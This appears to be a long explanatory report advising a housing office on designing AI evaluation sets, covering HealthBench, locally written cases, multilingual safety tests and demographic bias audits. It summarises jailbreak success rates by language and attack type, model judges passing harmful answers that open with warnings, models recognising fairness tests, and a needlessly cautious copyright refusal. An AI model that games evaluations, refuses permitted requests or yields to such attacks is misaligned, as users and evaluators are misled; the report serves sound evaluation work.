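*GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench more broadly, arguing that its physicians chose and weighted criteria without explaining their priorities or linking them to medical evidence. The concern about evidence may be less serious for its successor, HealthBench Professional. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, used a language model and manual checks to compare HealthBench Professional's 1,135 criteria with clinical guidelines. After setting aside 150 criteria on matters such as formatting, it found that the guidelines supported 881 of the other 985 (89%) and contradicted 28. However, agreement with a guideline doesn't show whether a criterion should be worth 3 points or 10.

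*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) classified 3,692 HealthBench items and found that 81.5% were in English, even though the benchmark involved physicians from 60 countries. The number of countries also doesn't show how many physicians came from each, or which health system the criteria were written for.

OpenAI used conversations written by doctors for HealthBench Professional, a benchmark it released in April 2026. About a third came from doctors looking for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI tested its own product for clinicians on this benchmark, where GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in that product and physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

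A model's score depends heavily on how difficult the selected conversations are. On the original benchmark, OpenAI's o3 scored 92.8% on the conversations with shared criteria, 59.8% on the full set and 31.6% on a subset chosen to be hard. Newer models still lose many points. In October and early November 2026, Hisada and colleagues tested 18 models on their 79 conversations. The best, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 0.56 on a plain Japanese translation and 0.63 on the version adapted for Japan. These scores aren't comparable with the English ones because the sample and many of the criteria differ.

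### What local authors added

Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, used much the same method as the Rwandan team. In three Kenyan counties, 145 nurses wrote 7,606 short case descriptions in English, of which 5,107 remained after exclusions. The team then took up to 46 cases from each of 12 areas of nursing, for a total of 507, including all 18 in palliative care and all 29 in critical care. This sampling corrected most of the imbalance between areas that a random sample would have kept, but the team judged 46 cases too few to compare models within a single area.

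The five models again outscored the clinicians, most clearly on including critical information, where the clinicians averaged 2.58 and the models 4.16 to 4.68. But the setup favoured the models. They were prompted to answer as a professor of primary healthcare, while most of the 51 clinicians had less than a year's experience and wrote by hand for a nurse who presumably knew the basics. The clinicians' median answer was 100 words, compared with 377 to 1,015 for the models. The graders also agreed poorly, with kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect) ranging from −0.10 to 0.55, so the small differences between models mean little.

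Local knowledge is easier to see in a test set that also covers law, finance, education and religion. For *Amplifying Global Voices* (2026), Rashid, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues worked with 213 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda to write 10,044 queries in seven languages that probe models for weaknesses. *Amplify Initiative* (2025), an earlier report on the project's first 8,091 queries, gives examples. One query repeats a belief that brushing with charcoal protects older men in Uganda from diabetes, another repeats a belief in Malawi that greeting a person with albinism causes madness, and a third asks about Nigeria's 1914 Marriage Ordinance. An author in California, or a model asked for "health misinformation in Africa", would be unlikely to come up with any of these. However, more than 60% of those first queries were in English.

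Rashid and colleagues used the queries to build a safety classifier from Gemma, an open Google model. This raised accuracy at detecting culturally unsafe queries about the region from 32% to 75%. The original model clearly missed many unsafe queries, but training on one kind of query usually improves detection of similar ones, and detecting an unsafe query is a different task from answering it well. A more direct test of local cases would give one system both local and imported cases on the same topics and compare the scores. Neither the Rwandan nor the Kenyan team did this. The main argument for using local authors is therefore the topics they wrote about, which seems a good enough reason.

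### Choosing between the designs

| | Rwanda | Kenya | HealthBench | Six African countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Community health workers | Nurses | Mostly a language model | Experts in several fields |
| Submitted questions per author | 71 | 52 | Not applicable | 47 in the final set |
| Language | Kinyarwanda, then English | English | Mostly English | Seven languages |
| Purpose of questions | Ask for advice | Ask for advice | Varied, some adversarial | Provoke unsafe answers |
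| Basis for scoring | Experts rate 11 qualities | Experts rate 11 qualities | Criteria for each conversation | Labels for topic, theme and social group |

General rating scales take little time to write, but an expert has to read every answer from every new version of the system. Specific criteria take a lot of expert time at the start, but a model judge or a trained non-expert can then apply many of them. An office that expects to change its system several times a year should probably write specific criteria, at least for its most dangerous cases, and use the Rwandan method to collect the questions.

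### The steps, and how each goes wrong

**Recruiting.** Experienced people are usually busy, and the six-country project had trouble recruiting them. It turned to younger professionals with at least three years' experience, which slightly lowered the quality of the queries. Of the 259 people it trained for the first 8,091 queries, only 155 contributed. Asking managers to recommend people, as in Rwanda, is quick but may favour the most capable and articulate workers. The housing office should also invite interpreters, tenants' groups and people who gave up on its service.

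A test set is better with many authors who each write a few cases, because results on one author's questions may be correlated, as they are for versions of one scenario. The Rwandan set kept about 56 questions per author. If results for the same author had a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be about 3.7, and the 5,609 questions would give about as much information as 1,500 independent ones.

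Training needs to explain the purpose of the test to question writers, but too much structure makes their questions tidier than real ones. The Rwandan team sensibly didn't teach its writers how to prompt a language model, but it did teach them to include every detail an expert would need, and the nurses rejected questions that fell short. In practice, a worried health worker may well forget to mention the child's weight. On the Japanese version of HealthBench, models did worst on context awareness, which includes asking for missing facts, so a set of complete questions will probably hide one of their main weaknesses.

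The office could ask advisers to write down a tenant's first message as closely as they can remember it, before adding details they learned later. Recording speech may help too, since many participants in the six-country project seemed more comfortable speaking than writing. Some people writing test cases will avoid sensitive subjects. In Uganda, participants worried about repercussions if they wrote queries about sexual orientation. Anonymous submission might help, or the office could ask someone at less risk to write those cases.

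Screeners should record why they reject a case. The Kenyan team did so when it reviewed the nurses' cases, but the Rwandan nurses did not, so nobody can separate the vague questions from the inaudible ones without listening to all 1,534 again. Inaudible recordings are useless, but vague questions should have their own slice of the test set, in which the best reply asks for the missing information.

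Later exclusions can unintentionally remove hard cases. The Kenyan team dropped 231 poor or incomplete clinician answers, along with their cases. The Rwandan team removed 18 questions on which the graders couldn't resolve their disagreements. Some of these were presumably difficult questions, which a test set needs. It is better to get a new answer for the case, or to report the disputed cases separately.

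The office should count the test cases in each cell of its grid every week while authors are still writing. If it already has many questions about broken boilers, for example, it can ask for questions about evictions. The six-country project's app showed authors only the topics in their own field and warned them about near-duplicates, which fixed some of the problems the team had with spreadsheets. A large "other" category suggests that the list of topics needs revising.

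A small trial of several translation tools can save a lot of correction. The Rwandan linguists left only 21% of the first tool's translations unchanged, but 96% of GPT-4o's. Some of that difference could come from linguists trusting fluent text, so supervisors should keep checking samples against the original recordings. The language labels that writers give their queries also need checking, because some in the six-country project were wrong.

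**Writing answers or criteria.** Each criterion should test one thing that a grader can check, such as "gives the date by which the tenant must reply to the court". The criterion "The response has no factually incorrect information" appears in eight of the 79 HealthBench conversations that Hisada and colleagues adapted, and one of their reviewers considered it impossible to judge. For each criterion, the writer should also record the rule or guideline it relies on and the date of that source, so that somebody can find every affected case when the source changes.

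Two qualified people who did not write the case should read it with its whole rubric, because someone who checks one criterion at a time will miss contradictions. Hisada and colleagues budgeted 15 minutes per reviewer for each case and did not tell reviewers whether a model or a physician had written the text. The model they used for drafting flagged some reversed points and unfinished sentences, but only the physicians caught criteria that were medically redundant or too demanding. Software can therefore do a first pass before the experts start.

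Staff who adjust the system after reading its failures will gradually fit it to those particular cases. The office should therefore set aside perhaps a third of the test cases, hide them from everyone who works on the system, and use them only to confirm that an improvement is real. It should hold back all the cases by certain writers rather than a random third of everyone's, because one writer's cases may share similar wording and subjects.

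Publishing the cases brings a similar risk, because model developers may train on them. Rutunda and colleagues published the 524 sampled questions and gave the full set to a Rwandan government health agency, which controls access, mainly so that the people who supplied the questions benefit from their use. Hisada and colleagues put a unique string of text in each published record, which makes it possible to trace leaks into training data but doesn't prevent them. Once staff have studied a held-back case to fix a failure, it belongs with the ordinary cases, and the office needs a replacement.

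## Covering languages: translation, adaptation and native writing

Most of the housing office's advisers and lawyers work in English, but its plan calls for 200 test cases in each of ten languages. The cheapest option is to machine-translate the English cases and have native speakers correct the result. Staff can also *adapt* the cases by replacing names, customs and legal references that don't fit the language's speakers. The third option is to collect *native-written cases*, which people living in the setting write in their own language.

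### What each method costs and misses

Translation is the usual choice. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers and found that many relied entirely on automatic translation of existing tests. Translation costs less than native writing mainly because the office can reuse its answer key. For 200 cases in each of ten languages, including English, it needs 200 expert answers and 1,800 corrected translations. If tenants write 200 new cases in each language, experts have to answer all 2,000, and somebody still has to translate 1,800 of them for experts who read only English. At the Rwandan project's rates of $5.43 for a GP's answer and $1.13 for language work, translation would cost about $3,100 and native writing about $12,900, before paying the writers. A housing office would pay different rates, and the ratio between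 the two totals depends mostly on how much more its experts earn than its translators.

Adaptation falls between translation and native writing. Hisada and colleagues allowed each reviewer 15 minutes per case. At that rate, two reviewers would need a combined 100 hours to each review the same 200 cases in one language.

Translated cases let the office compare languages question by question. Native-written cases don't allow this, because a low score in Somali may mean that Somali speakers asked harder questions. The office can still compare each language with a fixed standard, or put the same core of translated cases in every slice. Adapted cases are only roughly comparable across languages. The best model on the Japanese version of HealthBench scored higher after adaptation than on the plain translation, so part of an apparent language gap can come from criteria that don't suit the country.

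A translated test can only find harms that its original writers thought of. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry group, adds that translation can make prompts unnatural or shift their meaning. If a model has trained on the English test, the translation may not be new to it either. Adaptation fixes details that make no sense locally but keeps the original list of harms. Native writers add their own topics but leave out subjects they forget or would rather avoid, so each language has different gaps.

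The housing office has an easier task than a company that operates in ten countries, since the deadline for contesting an eviction is the same for all its tenants. But tenants write differently, and their expectations come from the housing systems they grew up with. A Korean tenant might call her deposit *jeonse*, the large lump sum that many tenants in Korea pay instead of monthly rent. A test case about deposits translated from English would not contain that word or the misunderstanding behind it.

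### The joint test by government institutes

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that used translated prompts, led by Singapore and run by government institutes from eight countries and the European Union in the months before February 2025. The institutes took 699 English prompts from three public datasets: 251 jailbreaks, 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. They used both people and software to translate these into nine other languages, and native speakers checked the translations. This produced over 6,000 new prompts, although some languages, such as Cantonese and Farsi, received only part of the set.

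The institutes ran the prompts on two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B. A third model rated whether each answer was *acceptable*, meaning safe and relevant. Native speakers then rated the same answers, and their ratings overrode the third model's where they differed.

On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. The published results don't identify which model is A and which is B. Every language scored above 80% on Model A and above 60% on Model B, and within about 10 to 15 points of English.

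| Language | Acceptability | Judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| English | Weakest on privacy | 5% or less |
| French | Within about 1 point of English overall; above 90% outside jailbreaks | 8.3% |
| Cantonese | No clear gap from English, but no jailbreak prompts | 5% or less |
| Mandarin | Below English; 65% and 67% on jailbreaks | 10.6% |
| Japanese | 80% and 93% on the 400 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property | 18.9% |
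| Korean | About 50% on jailbreaks for at least one model | 6.7% |
| Malay | Generally below English | 5% or less |
| Kiswahili | Up to 31 points between the two models | 5% or less |
| Farsi | 21 answers acceptable in English but not in Farsi | 8.9% |
| Telugu | Inconsistent, with some unreadable answers | 15.0% |

Both models were weakest against jailbreaks, especially outside English. Attacks on one model succeeded 26.3% of the time in English and 63.7% in Japanese, while the rates for the other were 23% and 33%. In Korean, 98 attacks succeeded that had failed in English, while only 29 failed that had succeeded in English. Results also depended heavily on the kind of attack. In French, more than 90% of answers were acceptable when the attacker disguised forbidden words, but only 20% were when the attacker manipulated the format of the output.

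On privacy, English unexpectedly scored about 8 points below the best other language on Model A and about 14 points below on Model B. English answers often opened with a warning and then gave the information anyway. A model may also give less help with requests it understands poorly, which would make the weaker languages look safer. One prompt was for a named pupil's exam results. In English, one model responded by requesting more details so that it could help. Both models refused the Telugu version, although they replied in English.

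### Where the judge and the graders disagreed

The model judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer because it began with a warning, even if harmful content followed. It also missed single dangerous details in otherwise sensible answers. When a user asked about a neighbour making unlicensed guns, the English answer advised reporting him and avoiding contact. The Farsi answer was similar but suggested talking to the neighbour directly, and the judge accepted it.

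The overall disagreement rates make the judge look better than it was. On those 400 Japanese prompts, which both models answered, the judge and the graders agreed on whether an answer was acceptable about 93% of the time. But the graders found 111 unacceptable answers, and the judge rejected only 52 of them. It never rejected an answer that the graders had accepted, so all its errors made the models look safer. An office that uses a model judge should therefore check what share of the unacceptable answers it catches in each language. The graders could see the judge's verdicts, which probably made them agree with it more often.

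The comparisons between languages are less certain than they look in the table. The institutes tested each language only once, although their earlier repeat runs in a few languages gave reasonably consistent results. Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu each had one grader, so the 15.0% for Telugu is the judge's disagreement with one person. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Vij and colleagues nevertheless attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers.

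For a housing office, the bigger limitation is that nearly all the prompts test whether a model refuses to help with something harmful, so a model could score 95% in Korean and still give Korean tenants the wrong court date.

### Hong Kong Cantonese under Canadian law

Canada's institute handled the Cantonese part of the joint test, and its experience shows how a competent translation can still produce invalid cases. Cantonese has no standard written form, so the team used traditional Chinese characters and adapted the wording to the Hong Kong dialect. The translation software kept switching to Mandarin and simplified characters, so a native speaker had to edit its output heavily, which offset much of the saving from machine translation.

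The team then judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some copyright prompts no longer tested whether a model would infringe copyright. One involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which came out of copyright in Canada at the start of 2016, 50 years after Eliot's death. A model can therefore print the poem for a reader in Toronto, and a refusal is needlessly cautious, but a grader who followed the original answer key would have marked printing it as wrong and refusing as right. Hong Kong also protects works for 50 years after the author's death, so a lawyer from either place could have removed the prompt before the test began.

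The models also rarely replied entirely in Cantonese to the Cantonese prompts. One replied entirely in English to half of them and entirely in Mandarin to 42%. The other replied in Mandarin to 43% and in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin to 42%. The lack of a clear gap between Cantonese and English is therefore weak evidence that the models were safe in Cantonese.

The housing office can avoid the legal mix-up if, before anyone translates, it records each language's dialect and script, where the readers live, whose law applies, and who will grade the answers. Its Cantonese cases might use Hong Kong wording and the housing law of the office's own city, with a grader who knows both.

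### Country-specific test sets and newer models

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is designed to find the harms that translation misses. For each of ten countries, it has 450 jailbreak prompts and 100 everyday requests that contain a cultural mistake. One Korean prompt is a request for help with a *jeonse* fraud. A request from France might mention chrysanthemums as a thank-you present, although the French associate them with death.

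They also tested newer models, released between 2025 and early 2026. Attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 47.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and 98.8% against Mistral Large 3, a successor to one of the models in the joint test. Average success rates by country ranged from 34.5% for the United States to 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of language. These rates aren't comparable with the joint test's, because the benchmark keeps only attacks that had already worked on at least one other model.

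Country-specific cases are worth including more for their coverage than for their difficulty. Attacks based on harms particular to one country succeeded only 1.1 points more often than attacks based on harms common to all ten countries, though the common ones also had local details. Models recognised 83.2% of cultural mistakes, such as throwing away bread in Turkey, when a short question centred on them, but only 49.9% when they were a minor detail of a longer task. Average recognition was about 47.5% for both English and local-language prompts. For this kind of failure, a case's cultural content seems to matter more than its language.

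The benchmark *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from regional rules on AI and uses models to generate test items directly in each language, mainly for testing safety filters. Another benchmark, *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), starts from South Asian harms, such as caste discrimination and false health remedies.

| | XL-SafetyBench | BabelSafe | IndicSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
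| Size | 5,500 cases, 10 countries | 51,000 items, 13 languages or regional variants | 500 prompts in each of 12 languages |
| Who drafted the cases | Models, with web search | Models, from 17 regulatory sources | Researchers, in English |
| What native speakers did | Two per country screened and ranked candidates | Ten people judged each of 80 sampled items per language | Translated every prompt; bilingual reviewers checked 50 to 100 per language |
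| Comparable across languages | Partly, through shared types of harm | No, because the rules differ | Yes, if the translations are sound |

None of the three is native-written in the strict sense, because models or English-writing researchers drafted all the cases. XL-SafetyBench gave native speakers the most control over the content. Two native speakers, who had each lived in the country for at least 15 years, checked each candidate independently, and either could veto it as unnatural or irrelevant. They agreed on 93% to 98% of these yes-or-no checks, but only moderately on how specific or sensitive a case was to the country, with a kappa of about 0.5. Models then rewrote the approved requests as disguised jailbreak prompts, but the instructions for reviewers cover only the plain requests.

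Five models labelled BabelSafe's items, and Zhao and colleagues kept an item only if at least four agreed. This probably removed many of the borderline cases that a high-stakes test needs. Native speakers reviewed about 2% of the items and agreed with the label 81.6% of the time on average, so nearly one label in five is open to dispute.

In IndicSafe's tests of ten models, all 12 language versions of a prompt received the same safety label only 12.8% of the time. This is good evidence that safety varies by language, but it doesn't mean that a Tamil speaker and a Hindi speaker usually get different treatment, because agreement across all 12 versions is a very demanding standard. If each language matched the usual label 84% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would match on only about one prompt in eight. Errors by the model judge also lower the figure. If the judge mislabelled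 one answer in ten at random, even a perfectly consistent model would get 12 matching labels only 28% of the time.

### Asylum seekers' questions in Farsi

A test of advice to asylum seekers comes closer to the housing office's work. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* used 30 English scenarios about matters such as sanctions, border checks and appeals, along with Farsi translations that a person had checked. The models Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small answered them. Three *guardrails*, programs that check a model's answers against a written policy, then scored the answers, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi. A bilingual researcher with experience of refugee issues also scored the answers.

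She gave all three models lower average scores in Farsi than in English. Mistral Small, for example, averaged 4.10 out of 5 in English and 3.55 in Farsi. A guardrail called FlowJudge, using the English policy, gave the same answers 4.20 in English and 4.65 in Farsi. It also scored GPT-4o higher in Farsi than in English. A charity that relied on FlowJudge would have concluded that Farsi speakers were getting the better service.

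Another guardrail, Glider, often scored the same answer differently when the policy was translated. The score changed by at least two points on a five-point scale for 22 to 32 of each model's 60 answers. Glider also criticised answers for terms they didn't contain. The study used one grader, 30 scenarios and a single run each of FlowJudge and Glider, so it can't establish precise error rates, but it shows that a checker needs its own test in every language.

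Recognising some of the failures required knowledge of asylum rather than of Farsi. Advice to contact their embassy is sensible for a tourist who has lost a passport, but it could expose a political refugee to arrest. When an Iranian in Milan asked how long he had to appeal, the models gave deadlines of around 15 or 30 days and weren't consistent between languages. The guardrails evaluated these answers even though they couldn't look up the law. The scenarios were useful despite being first written in English, because the people who wrote them understood asylum seekers' circumstances. An office that can't afford native writing in every language can get some of the same benefit by having people from each community help write the English cases.

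### Choosing a mix for ten languages

The Frontier Model Forum recommends tiers of coverage: full testing for priority languages, basic testing for others, and a minimum standard for languages with little data. Its brief is about weapons and cyberattacks, but tiers also suit a housing office. The office could translate the same 120 cases into all ten languages to compare results across languages and detect a large drop in quality. In the three or four languages that tenants use most, native speakers would write the remaining 80 cases, mainly about evictions and lost benefits. The other languages would use 80 adapted cases until the first results show which languages need more work.

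Group testing sessions are another way to collect native-written cases. Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, has held two regional events where people tried to make AI systems fail. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), participants from nine Asian countries tested models for stereotypes in English and regional languages at the first event in late 2024, and more than 80 people from 14 countries tested applications for data leaks at the second. The housing office could hold a similar session in an afternoon with a dozen tenants and an interpreter.

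### Checks for a bad language slice

Before testing, a native speaker who hasn't seen the originals should translate a sample of the cases back into English. In the joint test, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay. The softer prompt makes a model look safer, and a back-translation would have exposed the change. The translator should also say whether anyone in the community would send each message and what a good answer would be under local law. Formal wording is another warning sign. The joint test's Farsi prompts were formal, although Farsi speakers may well write to a chatbot informally.

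Staff should record the language of every answer. One model in the joint test replied in English to more than 75% of its Telugu prompts, and Malay answers drifted into Indonesian. A correct answer in the wrong language is a failure if the tenant can't read it, so it needs a separate label. Adding "please answer in Malay" to the test messages would hide the problem unless the live system sends the same instruction.

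Irrelevant and incoherent answers also need their own label. The Telugu grader in the joint test marked many answers harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. XL-SafetyBench counts such answers separately, which changes how safe some smaller models appear. Attacks on CroissantLLM, a French-English model, succeeded only 8.0% of the time, but 62.9% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent, and only 29.1% were proper refusals. If a system can't handle a language, the best reply is to admit it and offer an interpreter, and graders should give credit for that.

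Finally, a native speaker should read at least 20 answers from any slice that scores at least as well as English, starting with those a model judge passed. The score may be accurate, but it may also come from softened prompts, replies in English or a lenient judge.

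## Covering demographic groups

Two tenants who both write in English may still get different advice if one signs as Emily and the other as Lakisha. A vendor might describe 40% of its test cases as "diverse", but this figure could refer to any of three things:

- whether the answer changes when only the person's identity changes
- whether the system answers equally well on problems that mainly affect particular groups
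- whether the people grading the answers include members of those groups

A system can give every demographic group the same answers and still serve some groups badly. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer about incontinence that covers only women who have given birth. A system that gives everyone this answer treats men and women identically but doesn't help the men.

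### How to build a counterfactual pair

A *counterfactual pair* is two test cases that are identical except for one trait of the person described. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes a 38-year-old who has had pain in the left side for three hours, has vomited twice and can't sit still. One version might call the patient a Black woman and another a White woman. The model rates the pain from 0 to 10 and chooses a type of painkiller. In the housing office's pair, a tenant two months behind on the rent asks to pay in instalments, and only the name at the bottom of the request changes.

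The office should vary traits that the live system could detect and that might affect the answer. Sagae and colleagues point out that a trait can matter a lot in one application and very little in another. For questions about rent arrears, the office should probably test income and disability before religion.

Before running the test, an expert should write down which parts of the answer must stay the same and which may change with the person's demographic group. A woman of 38 may need a pregnancy test before a CT scan, for example, but her sex is no reason to take her pain less seriously.

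The case also has to require the model to make a judgment. In their pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. Copied ratings could not reveal bias, so they removed the patient's rating from the case.

Next, the office should run each version several times to measure the *noise floor*, which is how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. Ministral 3, a small open model, gave different answers about strong opioids in 17.1% of pairs of runs on the same prompt. When the patient's identity also changed, the rate was 18.8%. An auditor who hadn't measured the noise floor might have blamed nearly all of the 18.8% on race and sex. Random changes tend to cancel out in an average, so the average gap between groups is more useful than the share of answers that changed.

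A test set also needs several names for each group. Gemma 3, a Google model, rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men, but almost all of the gap came from one name. Its ratings for the other groups were 0.133 points higher than for Greg Baker and only 0.010 higher than for Todd Walsh. An audit with Greg Baker as its only White man would have reported the effect of one name as a difference between groups.

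The office should check that its test could have found a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, added artificial gaps of known size to a set of rankings. Their method measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably tell a gap of 0.10 from zero. A "no difference" result from that method therefore rules out only fairly large gaps.

### Stating identity or implying it

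The office can state a trait or imply it, and this choice can reverse the result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts asking for advice about symptoms, starting salaries and legal rights. They signalled race in four ways and separately asked the models to guess the user's race.

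| Cue for a Black user | How often GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A label in the system's memory | 99.3% | Few users state their race |
| A first name | 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list of names | Names also suggest social class |
| African American dialect | 9.7% | Wording and reading level change too |
| Earlier conversations by a Black user | Under 2% | Topic and length change too |

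In a test of three models on three tasks, eight of the nine combinations had at least one cue to the user's race that showed better outcomes for Black users and another that showed better outcomes for White users. An auditor who used a single cue would have reached a different conclusion about the direction of the gap than the majority of cues supported 32.4% of the time.

A cue can affect a model's answer even if the model doesn't link it to a group. OLMo 2, an open model, never identified people writing in African American dialect as Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. The grammar itself may have affected its answers. The cause matters for fixing the problem, but a tenant who gets worse advice because of how she writes is worse off either way.

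The office should test the cues its live system receives and report the results for each cue separately. If the system receives names and free text but no ethnicity field, the office should test names and dialect first.

### When the answer should differ

Some differences between two answers are correct. A disabled tenant may have a legal right to adjustments that other tenants don't have, and the likely cause of a fever depends on where the patient lives. But the ideal answer to a kidney function calculation is the same for patients of different races. Pfohl and colleagues therefore had graders judge three things about each pair of answers: whether the ideal answers should differ, whether the actual answers did, and whether the two together showed bias. Health equity experts were more likely than physicians to think the ideal answers should differ, so the office shouldn't leave this decision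 to one kind of expert.

A test set that always expects the same answer for different groups would give full marks to a system that ignores identity altogether. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models recognise when groups should be treated differently. For example, the US military draft applies to men but not women. They found that existing methods of reducing bias may make models worse at this.

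*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models often have information about the relevant difference but default to equal treatment as a shortcut. Prompting them to identify relevant differences before deciding improved results across four benchmarks and ten models. The housing office could try the same approach, and should include some test pairs in which the correct answer changes.

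### What recent audits found

The best-known medical audit found large differences between demographic groups, though the models it tested are now old. The first version of *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) presented each of 500 invented emergency cases in 24 forms, 23 with a demographic label and one without. Nine models decided how urgent the case was, what tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to recommend a mental health assessment.

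The published version covered 1,000 cases and 32 patient backgrounds and produced more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income, and more often advised no further tests for those labelled as low-income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the differences remained after correction for multiple comparisons and that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported them. Prompts designed to reduce the bias helped in 67% of GPT-4o cases (UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*).

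The size of the effect depended heavily on the trait and the decision. In the first version, all nine models showed significant differences in mental health recommendations. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend an assessment for homeless patients than for patients with no label. Only two models showed significant differences in urgency, the largest about 3%.

Audits of newer models have found much less bias by race and sex. In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 models, some in several configurations, on six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician. None of their 1,386 comparisons with a White male patient remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On the clinician's cases, all but one of the 238 differences in pain ratings were reliably smaller than a quarter of a point. The results for opioids were less precise. A few differences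 remained significant under a weaker correction applied within each model, and all favoured Black patients. The choice of model mattered far more. One model gave the White male patient the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers, and another did so in 93%.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. When models ranked four candidates, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic effect the researchers measured. A housing office that uses a model to rank applicants should therefore shuffle the order, which takes almost no effort.

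Both 2026 audits varied only race and sex, so they do not show that the problem has gone away. Many of the largest effects in the 2024 audit involved housing, sexual orientation and gender identity. Young and Matthews also cite a triage audit that found harmful changes linked to a history of homelessness, psychiatric illness or substance use, but not to race, language or insurance.

Models may also show little bias on textbook cases. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* used deliberately ambiguous cases. Given the same symptoms, models diagnosed anorexia in 46.4% of the Asian patients, 25.4% of the White patients and 7.4% of the Latino patients. They diagnosed major depression in 71% of the Latino patients and 24.8% of the White patients. An office with a limited budget should probably concentrate its pairs on ambiguous cases and on stigmatized traits, such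 as homelessness or mental illness.

Public bias scores are a poor basis for choosing a vendor. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) ran ten audit tools on ten leading models. The tools generally detected bias but ranked the models differently. Their rankings for age bias seemed to agree, but that agreement disappeared under the stricter model-inclusion rule used elsewhere in the study.

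### The objection that labels are artificial

Few people begin a message by stating their race and sexual orientation. A model may take an unexplained label as a hint that the trait is relevant, since a doctor who writes "bisexual man with a sprained wrist" would normally have a reason for including it. Models also recognise obvious tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models identical applications side by side under different names and later asked what the request was for, the models said it was a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked all such candidates equally, so the test did not show how they would treat real applicants.

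In some systems, however, a labelled test case looks much like a real prompt. A hospital's software may add details from the patient's chart to the prompt, and a housing application may have boxes for age, disability and family size. A chatbot with memory may store such facts for months.

Where labels would be unrealistic, the office can hide the comparison by never showing the model both versions. If the task is to rank applicants, the applications should differ in quality, with each group getting strong and weak ones equally often. With this design, model outputs mentioned a fairness test unprompted only 2% of the time.

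Using only real messages wouldn't solve the problem, because groups ask about different things. If older tenants get worse answers, their age may be the cause, or they may ask harder questions. Vohra and Ravikiran failed to separate identity from content in one of their own checks. Applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but those names were on weaker applications, and the gap fell to 0.01 when the applications were the same. The office needs artificial pairs to isolate the effect of identity, and real messages to find out what each group asks.

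### Questions about a group's own needs

Counterfactual pairs can't show whether a system handles problems that mostly affect one group. For example, if a woman needs to leave a shared tenancy without alerting a violent partner, changing only her ethnicity doesn't produce a useful comparison. The office has to write such cases separately and judge the replies against a fixed standard.

EquityMedQA, which Pfohl and colleagues built at Google, was an early attempt to do this in medicine. It has 4,619 examples in seven sets, including some counterfactual pairs. One set has 300 questions about topics such as access to care and maternal deaths in the United States. For another, the team invented 52 patients, each with a different tropical disease. One is a young woman who regularly fetches water from a stream and has a burning swelling on her leg, which points to Guinea worm. A third set contains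 typos, half-finished sentences and prejudiced assumptions.

Health equity experts found bias in 12.6% of answers to EquityMedQA, compared with 3.0% of answers to ordinary health questions. The answers came from Med-PaLM 2, a Google model that is now several generations old, so the difference between the rates is more informative than either rate alone. Graders generally found less bias in answers to model-written questions than in answers to human-written ones. The Rwandan and Kenyan projects are more recent, but they sorted their questions by medical topic rather than by patients' demographic group.

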